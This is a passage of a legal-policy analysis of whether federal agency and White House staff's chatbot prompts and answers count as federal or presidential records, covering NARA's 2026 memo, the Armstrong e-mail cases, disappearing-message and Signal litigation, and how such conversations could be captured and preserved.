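The rule on intermediary records may matter more in practice than the definition of a record. Reporters in Washington State used the state's public records law to obtain city workers' conversations with ChatGPT. They found that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham, asking the state for money for a Native American tribe, came word for word from the chatbot. Media lawyer Steve Zansberg recounts this in an article excerpted in Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026). A federal agency that treated ChatGPT's draft as an intermediary record could have deleted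 it once the letter was finished, and the letter alone would not have revealed the copying.

### Whether the memo shields decisions from oversight

A month after NARA issued the memo, the law and policy site Just Security published a critique by Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*. They warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight".

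Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to summarize forty grant applications, and the summary leaves out the strongest one. Her recommendation gives sensible reasons for choosing among the rest. An inspector who reads only the recommendation will find nothing wrong, because the error is in the chatbot's summary and nobody kept the conversation.

Democracy Forward, a legal organization, has sent dozens of records requests about AI to more than fifteen agencies. According to Zansberg, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) both refused its requests for chatbot prompts and answers used in making official policies. HUD cited the FOIA exemption that protects internal deliberations. A requester can challenge that refusal in court, but has much less to challenge if the agency never had a record. Zansberg argues that prompts and outputs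 used for public business should generally count as agency records. When he wrote, no court had published a decision on whether FOIA or a state records law covers them.

NARA bases its position mainly on the wording of the FRA. Congress made preservation part of the definition of a record, so NARA could not tell agencies that everything an employee types is one. It also notes that AI is new to agencies and that no single policy would suit them all. Agencies' policies on AI materials must still cover substantive decisions and "make possible a proper scrutiny by the Congress", so an agency that left no account of an important decision would be going against the memo.

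NARA has the better argument about abandoned research. The public loses little when a few unused questions disappear, and agencies have never had to keep every rough note. Ramzanali and Mullins's concern is much stronger for an answer that influenced a decision, because an agency can document the decision properly and still lose the evidence that a chatbot got something wrong. The FRA's wording doesn't require this, since "appropriate for preservation" covers material that an agency should have saved but didn't. NARA mentions capture both in its reading of "received" and in its list of likely records, which gives agencies a reason to think they can safely leave a conversation in the app.

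### Whether the White House could borrow NARA's reasoning

The PRA's definition has no equivalent of "preserved or appropriate for preservation", so a record's value matters only when the White House wants to dispose of it. The President must then consult the Archivist and, if the Archivist has to inform Congress, wait at least 60 legislative days, according to GSA's *Records management guidelines*.

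The white paper scenario would therefore turn out differently at the White House. An aide who asks exploratory questions for a presidential speech and then drops the topic has still created prompts in the course of official activities. NARA based its conclusion about the agency employee on statutory words that Congress left out of the PRA, so a White House lawyer cannot rely on them.

The lawyer has a stronger argument about the word "received", which appears in both laws. The laws are in the same title of the U.S. Code, and courts often presume that Congress uses a word consistently in related statutes. NARA also has long experience with both kinds of records. If NARA thinks an agency hasn't necessarily received an answer stored on OpenAI's servers, a court might find it odd to say that the White House has received the same answer.

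The White House has also borrowed the description of federal records before. White House Counsel David Warrington's memo of April 2, 2026, told EOP staff what to preserve after OLC called the PRA unconstitutional. His instructions began with NARA's description of federal records as information "made or received in connection with the transaction of public business". *Declaration of Kayvan Farchadi* (Farchadi, 2026), part of a court filing for the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, includes the memo as an attachment.

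But he stopped before the part about preservation. He told staff to preserve "any material related to the performance of their duties" and to save whatever they create or edit on an EOP laptop or the EOP network. He didn't mention chatbots, though a White House lawyer might try to extend his large exception for text messages to cover them. Even so, his general instruction is broader than NARA's test for agencies, and it is hard to cite as support for leaving a chatbot's answer in the app.

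The PRA's filing rule is one reason not to use NARA's reading of "received" at the White House, and the difference between the PRA and FRA definitions of records is another. Under the FRA, it hardly matters whether "received" includes capture and official use, because the rest of the definition also depends on what the agency keeps and why. Under the PRA, those conditions would have to come from the word "received" alone.

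The duties to document official work also differ. Agencies must document their "organization, functions, policies, decisions, procedures, and essential transactions". The President's duty, as Stuessy describes it, extends to "activities" and "deliberations". Asking a chatbot about the likely consequences of a decision before making it is a form of deliberation. It would be strange to read the PRA as covering a President's deliberations but not most of the answers he considered.

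NARA limited the memo's guidance to the FRA and doesn't claim that it applies to the White House. Even under the FRA, it wrote "not necessarily". It also couldn't impose the guidance on the President's staff, because it "has no authority to enforce records management within the White House", according to its *Presidential Records* page.

Even if a court accepted the White House lawyer's reading, it would affect only the outputs, because staff create their own prompts. The United States would own Trump's question about Maduro, but Grok's answer might not be part of any official files. A historian could learn a good deal from the question alone, but Congress is unlikely to have intended to split a conversation that way. The better view is that NARA's reasoning applies only to agencies.

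### Which White House offices fall under which law

Raskin and Garcia's letter covers advisers throughout the EOP. In a 2007 opinion, *Applicability of the Presidential Records Act to the White House Usher's Office*, OLC explained that Congress applied the PRA to the President and to EOP units that are not "agencies" under FOIA and the FRA.

GSA names these units among those that create presidential records:

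- the White House Office
- the Office of the Vice President
- the Office of Policy Development
- the Council of Economic Advisers
- the National Security Council
- the National Economic Council
- the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and Intelligence Oversight Board
- the Office of Administration.

Seven other EOP offices have federal records officers, according to the National Archives' *Federal Records Management* contact list, updated in August 2025:

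- the Office of Management and Budget (OMB)
- the Office of Science and Technology Policy
- the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative
- the Council on Environmental Quality
- the Office of National Drug Control Policy
- the Office of the National Cyber Director
- the Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator.

A contact list isn't a legal ruling, and agencies submit the entries themselves, but the division has been stable. The 2017 *Presidential Record Keeping FAQ* lists the same PRA offices as GSA does. The George W. Bush Presidential Library sorts the main Bush-era offices the same way, although its federal column omits the cyber director and the intellectual property coordinator. CBS News named the National Security Council and the Council of Economic Advisers among those Judge Bates ordered in May 2026 to comply with the PRA.

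An office's title doesn't reliably indicate its status. GSA's test is whether a unit "solely" advises and assists the President. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the President in the everyday sense, but it keeps federal records. The Office of Administration, which provides computer support and other services to the EOP, looks more like an ordinary government department. But OLC concluded in *Whether the Office of Administration Is an Agency (2007)* that it isn't an agency, because it is entirely a presidential creation and its duties don't extend beyond the EOP.

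An office's legal status can also change. The National Security Council had acted as an agency for years, including by answering FOIA requests, but in 1994 the Clinton administration declared that it was not one. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1995), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia criticized the council for having "suddenly changed course" and rejected the change. The appeals court reversed that ruling the following year, so a prompt from the council's staff now comes under the PRA.

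Until the courts settle whether DOGE is an agency, it is uncertain which test applies to its employees' prompts. Nextgov's *Judge orders DOGE to comply with FOIA requests* (2025) quotes a White House official insisting in March 2025 that DOGE was "not subject to FOIA, only PRA". Judge Christopher Cooper had found that the U.S. DOGE Service was probably an agency, citing its role in cutting federal jobs and dismantling the U.S. Agency for International Development. American Oversight, one of the plaintiffs before Judge Bates, lists the same service among the bodies he ordered to follow the PRA. Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* reports that on October 13, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to review a decision allowing limited fact-finding on whether DOGE is an agency.

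Raskin and Garcia's claim is therefore too broad for the seven offices that keep federal records. A careful reader could narrow it using the PRA's definition, which the letter quotes in its first footnote. But the White House could fairly reply, citing NARA's memo, that a trade negotiator's unused chatbot query doesn't have to be saved.

### The same question at the budget office and the White House

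Suppose an analyst at OMB and an aide in the White House Office each ask ChatGPT, for work, what would happen to rural hospitals if the government cut a particular grant by 10 percent. They use identical wording.

If the analyst and the aide both then lose interest, the analyst's case closely resembles NARA's white paper scenario. Her prompt and the answer are likely non-records, which she can delete without a records schedule. The aide created her prompt in the course of assisting the President, so it is a presidential record, and the answer is too, on the better reading of "received". The White House has to keep the aide's prompt and the answer at least until it has consulted the Archivist about disposing of them.

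Suppose each of them pastes the answer into a memo opposing the cut and sends it to her boss. The analyst's answer is probably a federal record, because she has saved it in an agency system and used it for official business. OMB can probably treat any separate copy of the answer as an intermediary record and destroy it once the memo is finished. Her prompt is harder to classify if it exists only in ChatGPT, because she made it and used it for her work but never captured it. The aide's prompt, answer and memo are all presidential records, and she can't use the agency schedule to delete the prompt or the answer.

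The aide's conversation has stronger protection against deletion, but the public must wait longer to see it. Anyone can file a FOIA request for the analyst's surviving records now, although OMB might withhold them as deliberative, as HUD did. Under the PRA's normal schedule, the public can't request the aide's records until January 2034.

If the analyst also e-mails her memo to the aide, the copy OMB keeps is a federal record and the copy the aide receives is a presidential record. ChatGPT's answer would remain in the White House files even if OMB later destroyed its copy under an agency schedule. Her original question would remain there only if she had included it in the memo.

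## What disputes over e-mail, messaging apps and social media settled

In the 1980s, staff in the Executive Office of the President printed e-mails for the files and treated the electronic versions as disposable. Researchers sued, and the courts had to decide how much of an electronic exchange a saved copy must include. An analyst who e-mails a memo containing ChatGPT's answer but not her question similarly preserves only part of the exchange.

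### Why a printout did not replace an e-mail

The National Security Council and other offices in the Executive Office of the President had internal e-mail from the mid-1980s. About 1,300 employees could use it, and some of their messages were as long and substantive as formal memos. In the Iran-Contra affair, officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to help Nicaraguan rebels. Oliver North, a council aide, had destroyed paper files, but investigators found evidence of the scheme in the e-mail system.

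On January 19, 1989, the day before Ronald Reagan left office, a research group called the National Security Archive used FOIA to request everything on the e-mail systems. Along with the journalist Scott Armstrong and others, the group also sued to stop the government from destroying the messages.

The government replied that it had told employees to print any e-mail that qualified as a federal record, or to put its contents in a memo. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was not enough. A printout showed only what had been on the screen, while the computer also stored distribution lists, user directories and receipts that recorded when someone opened a message. A printed e-mail might be addressed only to "List A", so a later reader could not tell which officials had received it, or when.

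The judges reasoned in four steps:

1. Substantive e-mails meet the FRA's definition of a record.
2. The only provision that could let an agency stop treating them as records covers "extra copies" that it keeps for convenience.
3. Two versions are copies only if they contain the same significant information. The e-mails and their printouts often didn't, which made them at most "kissing cousins".
4. The electronic originals therefore remained records, and the agencies needed the Archivist's approval to destroy them.

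The government also argued that agencies could decide the missing details were not "appropriate for preservation". The judges accepted that an agency has some discretion over whether a particular document is a record. But they would not let it remove the same details from every document, especially when the e-mails covered seven years and the agencies had never surveyed what was in them. Agencies did not have to save every document and could still discard trivial messages with the Archivist's approval, but they had to check periodically whether employees were following the rules.

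If a White House aide pastes Claude's answer into a document and deletes the conversation, the document may leave out her prompt, the files she uploaded, the date and the name of the model. A historian would need those details, much as a reader of an old memo needs the "to" and "from" lines. If the aide's account contained them, the pasted text is not a full copy of the conversation. The court was interpreting the FRA, but its reasoning suits the PRA well, because the PRA also excludes extra copies and lacks the phrase about preservation that the government relied on.

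The comparison is weaker for information that only the chatbot company has. In *Armstrong*, the missing details were on the government's own computers, and the judges called that a key fact. A chatbot company may log the exact version of its model and the hidden instructions behind an answer, but the White House may never have had that information. *Armstrong* supports saving whatever the user's account displays or lets her export, but it does not clearly require the White House to collect the company's internal logs.

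A later case limited what researchers could demand. NARA dealt with the missing sender and recipient details, then let agencies delete electronic originals after copying them into their files. Judge Paul Friedman ruled against that policy in 1997. Government Technology reported that he cited other useful features of electronic records, such as better searching and indexing. The appeals court reversed his decision in 1999. A plain text export of a chatbot conversation may therefore be acceptable, even if it is less convenient than the app, as long as nothing significant is missing.

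### From printing messages to archiving accounts

*Declaration of Jason R. Baron* (2026) describes what the government did next. Baron became the government's lead lawyer in *Armstrong* in 1992 and later spent 13 years as NARA's director of litigation. He is now a professor at the University of Maryland, and he wrote the declaration to support a lawsuit against the current White House's records policy. He is therefore a witness for one side, but he has both defended and criticized the government's practices.

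Baron helped create an automated archive for White House e-mail, which began operating in 1994. He cites a 2024 estimate that 643 million presidential e-mail records survive from the Reagan administration through Trump's first term.

Federal agencies took longer to automate. They told employees to print important e-mails or drag them into electronic folders, and Baron recalls that compliance was "minimal" because the work was such a burden, especially for senior officials. In 2014 NARA offered agencies an approach called Capstone. An agency designates its most senior officials and keeps all their e-mail records permanently, and it keeps other employees' messages for up to seven years. More than 250 parts of the government have adopted Capstone, and in 2023 NARA expanded it to cover texts and chat messages.

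The history of e-mail suggests that a rule requiring aides to save their important chatbot conversations would fail, even if the aides meant well. Automatically archiving whole accounts would work much better, but only for accounts the White House controls, so it would have missed a session on Musk's phone.

Baron also criticizes how the 2026 records guidance treats text messages. Warrington told staff to preserve a text only if it is the sole record of a decision or government action, or if it contains unique information. He compared the burden of saving every text to that of transcribing phone calls and meetings. Baron objects that a text is already a written document and needs no transcription. A typed chatbot conversation is also already in writing.

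The guidance includes an invented exchange between two aides about a plan the President has approved. Staff must preserve the exchange if one aide says he will text the agencies, but can delete it if the other drafts an e-mail about the approval and reports that the e-mail is "in your inbox". Baron points out that the e-mail might not record who met the President, and that its recipient might delete it. An aide who summarizes a chatbot's advice in a memo and then deletes the conversation takes the same risk, because she may leave out something that only a later reader would recognize as important.

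### Why the court would not police disappearing messages

In January 2017, four days after Trump's first inauguration, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House staff were using apps that erase a message once the recipient has read it. In March, Jason Chaffetz, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, and Elijah Cummings, its senior Democrat, wrote to the White House to ask how it was preserving such messages. A White House official answered about a month later that all staff had received training on the PRA. Chaffetz and Cummings's letter is an obvious model for Raskin and Garcia's, but members of both parties signed it, including the committee's chairman.

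Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and the National Security Archive then sued for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a clear legal duty. But the White House Counsel had already circulated a memo in February that prohibited staff from using instant messaging and "other internet-based means of electronic communication" for official business. An e-mail the same day named Snapchat, Confide and Slack. Under the memo, staff who nevertheless created or received a presidential record on such an app had to send a screenshot or other copy to their official e-mail, which the White House archived automatically.

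The memo was decisive in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) v. Trump*. Tatel (2019) wrote for the appeals court that the White House had told its staff to do what the Act requires. CREW cited news reports that staff had kept using the apps anyway. Tatel accepted that questions remained about "what is actually happening in the White House", but concluded that the court had no power to answer them. Judges would have had to check how staff communicated from day to day, and Congress had tried to keep outsiders from interfering in a President's daily operations. CREW conceded that courts can't review those operations.

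If a White House had a written rule requiring staff to save chatbot conversations, this precedent would make it very hard to sue over violations, even if the President routinely ignored the rule. The ruling did not excuse anyone from preserving records. Tatel did not find that staff had complied or hold that disappearing messages fall outside the Act.

He also left open whether courts can review a White House decision to exempt a whole class of records. CREW argued that they can under the 1993 *Armstrong* ruling, which lets judges examine guidelines on what counts as a presidential record. The White House argued that courts can't review any claim that a President has violated the Act. This disagreement would matter if White House lawyers declared that chatbot conversations are never presidential records.

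The 1993 ruling doesn't clearly help the lawmakers, because its judges worried that a White House would label too much material presidential and so hide agency records from FOIA requests. With an exemption for chatbots, the White House would instead label too little material presidential. Judge Bates nevertheless relied on the 1993 precedent in the historians' lawsuit. According to the brief from Members of Congress, the appeals court was due to hear argument in that case on October 16, 2026.

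Chatbot conversations are easier to preserve than messages on these apps. An app such as Confide erases messages by design, often before anyone thinks about records. A chatbot usually keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, so an aide who forgets to save it can often do so days later. However, the screenshots that Tatel accepted are a poor way to save hours of conversation, and they could leave out the same kinds of detail as the printouts in *Armstrong*. It is unclear whether the 2017 memo's ban would have covered chatbots. Asking Grok a question is "internet-based", but the White House's lawyers were thinking about messages between people.

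### Deleted tweets and missing private messages

No court decided whether Trump's tweets were presidential records. NARA and the White House worked out the practice themselves, with poor results.

In March 2017, two Democratic senators asked whether the White House was saving the President's tweets, including those he deleted. David Ferriero, then the Archivist, replied that White House lawyers were regularly consulting his staff about the PRA (National Archives, 2017). According to Nextgov's *White House says it is keeping deleted presidential tweets* (2017), he said that NARA had advised the White House to save every tweet Trump posted in the course of his official duties. The advice covered Trump's personal account as well as the official one. Ferriero added that the President, not NARA, decides what is a presidential record.

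Five years later, Ferriero (2022) told the House Oversight Committee that the first Trump White House had failed to capture some social media records. The committee's Democratic chairwoman, Maloney (2022), listed what he had reported:

- The White House hadn't adequately captured all of Trump's official tweets, including those he deleted.
- It hadn't saved content he deleted from his other accounts, or preserved his Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat accounts after the companies suspended or banned him.
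- It had apparently failed to save his direct messages, the private messages that social media users send each other.
- It hadn't captured presidential records from the Twitter accounts of seven aides, including Ivanka Trump and Mark Meadows.

Ferriero said that Facebook and Snapchat had been unable to give NARA access to the deleted material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump White House didn’t preserve social media records, National Archives warns* (2022). He didn't consider private groups' copies of deleted tweets official presidential records, because NARA couldn't be sure that they were complete. His successor, acting Archivist Debra Steidel Wall, acknowledged that NARA did not have "custody of everything we should", according to KSL's *Archives*.

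NARA now says on its *Records Released In Response to Presidential Records Act (PRA) questions* page that it is preserving the administration's official social media content and deleted posts from Trump's two main Twitter accounts.

NARA's handling of the tweets helps Raskin and Garcia in one respect, because the agency treated official posts as records even though Trump made them through a personal account on a private company's website. By the same reasoning, an official question to Grok doesn't become a personal record just because the President used his own account. But a tweet is a public statement, so it is easier to connect to his duties than a private question, and outsiders can copy it before he deletes it. A chatbot conversation is more like the direct messages that the White House apparently failed to save.

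Similar problems have returned on Truth Social, which Trump has used in his second term. In February 2026 his account posted a video about alleged fraud in Georgia's 2020 election that depicted Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. The post was removed later that day. CREW (2026) asked Warrington and the official performing the Archivist's duties to preserve it. CREW argued that the video concerned current government business because federal agents had seized ballots in Georgia the previous month and Trump had praised their work.

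Trump said he had watched only the first part and suggested he had given the link to someone else to post. CREW still treated the post as a likely presidential record, partly because he had told staff to publish it. The same reasoning would support treating Grok prompts as records if Musk typed Trump's questions at Trump's direction. CREW was arguing as an advocacy group, though, and wrote only that the post "appears to be" a presidential record.

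In October 2025, after reports that Trump had meant a public post addressed to Attorney General Pam Bondi as a private message, Garcia and Representative Suhas Subramanyam wrote to the chief executives of Truth Social and X. They asked both companies to preserve private messages and other data belonging to members of the administration since January 20, 2025 (Office of Congressman Suhas Subramanyam, *Congressman Suhas Subramanyam and Ranking Member Robert Garcia Investigate*, 2025). Raskin and Garcia addressed their later chatbot letter to Trump. Similar letters to xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity would have been sensible, because those companies might be able to stop a deletion that the White House doesn't know about. The companies could refuse, but there would be a record that they had been asked.

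### What the Signal case adds

In March 2025, senior officials used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to coordinate military strikes in Yemen. They had set messages to delete automatically, and the public learned about the chat only because they had accidentally added a journalist. The watchdog group American Oversight sued Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and four other agency heads under the Federal Records Act. One of them, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, was also the acting Archivist.

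In *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the group part of what it wanted. He found that the agencies' written policies were probably adequate because they told employees to copy any government business, whether planning a holiday party or an airstrike, from an outside messaging app into an official system.

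Boasberg was describing the agencies' own policies for messages, not defining a federal record. Those policies sound much stricter than NARA's 2026 memo on AI, under which an agency employee's abandoned chatbot questions are probably not records. An agency could still adopt an equally broad policy for chatbots under that memo.

Boasberg treated deleted and surviving messages differently. American Oversight had argued that Signal keeps no copies on its servers and that nobody can recover a deleted message. The judge accepted this claim and concluded that he could do nothing about messages already deleted. For surviving messages, he ordered the agency heads to notify the Archivist and ordered Rubio, as Archivist, to ask the Attorney General to act. He refused to order the officials to preserve their messages while the case continued, because the FRA doesn't offer that remedy.

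A plaintiff seeking deleted records might do better in a chatbot case. Boasberg distinguished earlier lawsuits in which recovery still seemed possible, including one in which the government had never contacted the companies that supplied the applications. If an agency official deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI may still have a copy, and a judge could reasonably expect the government to ask for it. This comparison is much less useful for the White House because, as the judges in *Armstrong* explained, the PRA has no equivalent to the FRA procedure in which the Archivist asks the Attorney General to recover records.

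In January 2026, American Oversight raised the same concern about the President himself, after Trump posted screenshots of messages from French President Emmanuel Macron and NATO Secretary-General Mark Rutte that appeared to come from Signal or a similar app. The group said in *Demanding Answers on Trump’s Apparent Use of Auto-Deleting, Signal-Like Messaging App* (2026) that it had asked Warrington which app Trump used, whether it was set to delete messages, how the White House preserved his texts and what security protected them. Raskin and Garcia asked similar questions about chatbots nine months later.

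Messages from a French president about official matters are plainly material that Trump received in the course of his duties. Treating a chatbot's answer the same way requires the extra argument about the word "received". The answer is also less likely to survive elsewhere if Trump's copy is lost, whereas Macron presumably still has his side of the conversation.

### What is new about a chatbot

The earlier disputes all concerned messages people sent to each other or to the public, so investigators could look for another copy when one disappeared. A chatbot exchange has no human recipient who might save it, leak it or testify about it. The public knows about Trump's session with Grok only because other people were in the Oval Office at the time, and there would be no such witness if an aide consulted ChatGPT alone.

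The lack of a correspondent doesn't weaken the claim that the exchange is a presidential record, because the PRA's definition doesn't require one. A President's working notes can qualify even if he never shows them to anyone. But the lack of a correspondent gives White House lawyers a basis to argue that rules about messages don't apply to chatbots. It also makes losing a conversation more serious, because the loss may go unnoticed.

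With a consumer chatbot account, the company may hold the only complete copy of the prompts, and the White House may have no copy unless someone makes one. In *Armstrong*, by contrast, the government had nearly 6,000 backup tapes of its own e-mail systems, and the plaintiffs could ask a judge to protect them. Signal messages stayed on the officials' phones, some of which the government could photograph. Raskin and Garcia objected to "privately operated AI systems" on security grounds (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026), but private operation is as much a problem for preservation, as NARA learned from Facebook and Snapchat.

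Warrington's exception for text messages does not cover texts that contain unique information, so it would be of limited use to the White House even if it extended to chatbots. No one can reliably recreate a lost chatbot answer by asking again, so a chatbot's advice on how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture is unique unless someone has copied it in full. The exception could still cover answers to simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

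The closest legal precedent is the 1993 *Armstrong* decision, in which the judges decided what the government has to keep. The later rulings on Confide and Signal mostly concerned what a court could order. The *Armstrong* judges also rejected the argument the White House is most likely to make about chatbots, that a memo or printout preserves everything important. If Trump's staff wrote a memo after the Grok session that said only that Venezuelans would welcome Maduro's fall, *Armstrong* would be a good reason to keep the conversation too. The memo would not show how Trump phrased the question or whether Grok's answer included any warnings.

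*Armstrong* is of limited use to the lawmakers as a precedent because the court decided it under the FRA and the e-mails were already on government computers. The closest factual match for a private conversation on a company's servers is the apparent loss of Trump's direct messages during his first term, which also involved the PRA. No court ruled on that loss, so it is better evidence of how chatbot records could disappear than of how a judge would rule.

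## Capturing, keeping and eventually opening the conversations

The National Archives can take custody only of what a White House has saved, so whether a chatbot conversation survives usually depends on what someone does with it in the first few days. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an aide in the White House Office uploads a draft memo to ChatGPT and asks how Colombia might respond to a new tariff. Because she is working for the President, her prompt is a presidential record, and on the better reading of "received", the answer is too. Whether either is kept depends first on whose account she used.

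### Work accounts, private accounts and borrowed phones

If the White House bought the account, an administrator may be able to export every conversation and stop users from deleting any. In a 2015 bulletin that Baron quotes, NARA recommended that agencies capture their messages automatically, including those in accounts run by outside companies. The bulletin concerned messages between people, but the method works just as well when software writes the replies.

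In 2022 Baron urged the Senate to have agencies authorize particular messaging apps for official business, on government phones or on employees' own phones with archiving software installed. A White House could approve one or two chatbots in the same way. Banks and brokers have had to archive their messages for years. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced $63.1 million in penalties against 12 firms whose staff had used outside channels for communications that the firms had to preserve (Ramsden and Loring, *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI*, 2026).

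Managed phones can lose records too. Baron gives the SEC as one example of an agency that archives its senior officials' phones, but the report he cites is an inspector general's review of the "avoidable errors" that caused the agency to lose the text messages of its former chair, Gary Gensler.

If the aide uses her personal ChatGPT account on her own phone, the White House can't see the conversation and has a copy only if she makes one. Making a copy takes a minute or two, but she has to remember to do it before she deletes the conversation or loses access to the account.

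A borrowed phone is worse, because the person who asked the question may have no way to get back to the conversation. If Trump questioned Grok on Musk's phone in December 2025, Musk controlled whether the conversation was kept, even though the United States would own any presidential record in it. Someone on the President's staff should have asked Musk for a copy before he left the building.

An aide can also sign in to a personal account on a White House laptop. The Act's copying rule depends on whether the account is official, while the White House's archiving, as its technology director has described it, depends mostly on whether the device is.

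### Whether the 20-day copying rule covers chatbots

Congress added the copying rule, section 2209, in 2014. It prohibits the President, the Vice President and "covered employees" from using a non-official messaging account to create or send a presidential record unless they copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. If the rule applied to the aide's personal ChatGPT account, she would have until March 21 to forward a copy. A chatbot has no "cc" line, so she would probably have to export the conversation and e-mail it to her work address.

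The rule probably doesn't apply, because of how the section defines "electronic messages". According to govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, the term means e-mail and other messaging systems "used for purposes of communicating between individuals". A messaging account is any account that sends electronic messages. In ordinary English, and usually in statutes, an individual is a human being. ChatGPT is not a human being, so an account that the aide can use only to talk to ChatGPT is not a messaging account.

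Judge Bates's refusal to exempt informal texts may not help the lawmakers here. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he relied on the principle that Congress "says in a statute what it means". A judge who follows that principle should be as reluctant to remove the words "between individuals" as to add an exception that Congress left out.

The lawmakers have a better argument for some uses of Grok. Section 2209 depends on the kind of account someone used, and the record itself doesn't have to be a message. Users of Musk's social network X can both use Grok and send each other private messages there. An official who questions Grok through a personal X account has therefore arguably created a presidential record using an account that sends electronic messages. On that reading, the 20-day rule would apply if he used Grok through X but not through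 a separate Grok app. A court might avoid that odd result by limiting the section to messages between people.

Even then, the section might not cover the answers. It applies when someone "creates or sends" a record, whereas the main definition of a presidential record in the National Archives' *Presidential Records (44 U.S.C. Chapter 22)* (2016) also includes material someone "received". The aide created her question and received the reply. She might therefore have to forward only the question, unless a court treated the whole exchange as one record or decided that she had created the answer by asking for it.

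Two smaller gaps would cause trouble in practice:

- Outside the immediate staff, section 2209 uses "advise and assist", the wording that Congress replaced in the main definition. A researcher who assists but never advises could create presidential records without being subject to the copying rule.
- The Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Messaging Recordkeeping Requirements* notes that neither statutes nor regulations seem to define an official or a non-official messaging account. If an aide pays for her own chatbot subscription but registers it with her White House e-mail address, it is unclear which kind she has.

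Section 2203(a) still requires the President to ensure that his records "are preserved and maintained". That duty covers a chatbot conversation wherever it takes place. According to the American Historical Association, the injunction that took effect on May 26 requires White House offices to comply fully with the Act. But section 2203(a) has no deadline and doesn't specify where to send the copy. If the aide leaves her conversation on her phone until April, she hasn't missed any date in the statute, but if it then disappears, the White House has failed to preserve a record.

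A White House could easily fill the gap with its own policy. In March 2025, the White House told U.S. DOGE Service staff to "preserve all work-related communications and records, regardless of format", including official messages on personal devices, according to E Pluribus Unum's *U.S. National Archives reminds all officials that public records on Signal must* (2025). One paragraph would be enough to extend that instruction to the whole EOP, add a 20-day limit and mention chatbots by name.

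TIME placed the meeting in December 2025, so any section 2209 deadline for the Grok session fell no later than January 20, 2026. OLC did not call the Act unconstitutional until 71 days later, so the White House could not have relied on that opinion to explain a missed deadline.

### What the White House archives automatically

Robert Eisenhauer, the White House's director of information technology, described its archiving systems to Judge Bates in a written declaration. The Washington Times (2026) reported the main points:

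- The White House's e-mail settings prevent deletion, and a separate archive automatically captures every message.
- The system saves all electronic files that staff create on it.
- Government phones have text messaging and Apple's iMessage switched off by default. Staff can ask for ordinary text messaging for "valid work reasons", and the system then archives the texts.
- The archive keeps Signal messages even if the sender or the recipient has set them to disappear.

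Eisenhauer said he had kept all of these systems running after the OLC opinion, on the instructions of the White House Counsel's office. If his description is accurate, the White House is much better at keeping messages than it was in 2017, when it relied on staff to send screenshots to their e-mail.

Bates pointed out that Eisenhauer's declaration didn't address texts on personal phones. Under the 2026 records guidance, staff need only avoid such texts for government business "whenever possible". The guidance also has no instructions for records that the President himself creates. At the hearing, the government conceded that White House systems would not automatically preserve a record that the President made on a personal device. If Trump used a private phone to question Grok, the archiving that Eisenhauer described would not have captured the conversation.

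Using an official laptop might not preserve the conversation either. The systems described in The Washington Times's report capture e-mail, files, texts and Signal messages, and a ChatGPT conversation in a web browser is none of these. It stays only on OpenAI's servers unless someone copies it or the White House has a separate tool for capturing chatbot conversations. Eisenhauer may have had no reason to mention such a tool, since the plaintiffs had focused on text messages.

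In the meantime, the aide can protect the conversation by pasting it into a document on the White House network, where the system would save it. In Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records*, a White House spokesperson said that "emails and documents cannot be deleted from the White House system". That assurance covers only what is in the system, and a conversation in a personal chatbot account may never get there.

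### How long the company keeps its copy

If nobody at the White House has copied a conversation, the record lasts only as long as the company keeps it, which can depend on the product, the user's settings and whether the user has deleted anything. If an aide used a temporary chat that stayed out of her history, she might have to copy the answer before closing the window to keep it.

Ramsden and Loring, lawyers who advise companies on AI and records, warn that many AI tools keep as little as possible, often for good privacy reasons. They give the example of the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete.

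The order shows that a company may still have a conversation after a user has tried to delete it, and that a court can make the company keep it. But without the order, OpenAI would have deleted the logs, either at a user's request or routinely. An order in a copyright case could protect a White House conversation only by accident, and only while it was in force.

A records lawyer investigating the December session would need the terms that applied to that account in December 2025. The current terms for Grok or ChatGPT would not be enough, because companies can change their terms and a business customer may have negotiated different ones.

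For future conversations, Ramsden and Loring advise organizations to secure the right to export, preserve and delete their AI data, including logs, and to ensure that this right outlasts the contract. That is especially important for a White House, because its staff leave all at once at the end of a presidency and the next administration may have no interest in paying for their chatbot accounts. Ramsden and Loring also recommend testing whether the organization can put a conversation on hold, which is sensible because an untested export feature may leave out attachments.

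### What a usable copy includes

Ramsden and Loring list what an organization may need in order to reconstruct how AI contributed to a decision. Adapted to the aide's conversation, a good copy would include:

- her full prompt, with any earlier questions in the same conversation
- the answer as she saw it, including images and links
- the memo she uploaded, in the exact version that ChatGPT read
- any web pages or documents that the chatbot retrieved to write its answer
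- the date, the account and the person who asked, if that wasn't the account holder
- the name and version of the model, as far as her account displays them
- a note of who reviewed the answer and what the White House did next.

The note is different because the aide would have to write it separately from the conversation. As with a spoken exchange, the case for writing one is strong mainly when the answer influenced a serious decision.

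The retrieved pages are easy to overlook. Suppose the aide got an answer from ChatGPT that Colombia would retaliate within a week, based on a newspaper column that turned out to be wrong. A reader in 2034 who had only the answer might think the chatbot had made it up. A link to the column might not help, because web pages change and disappear.

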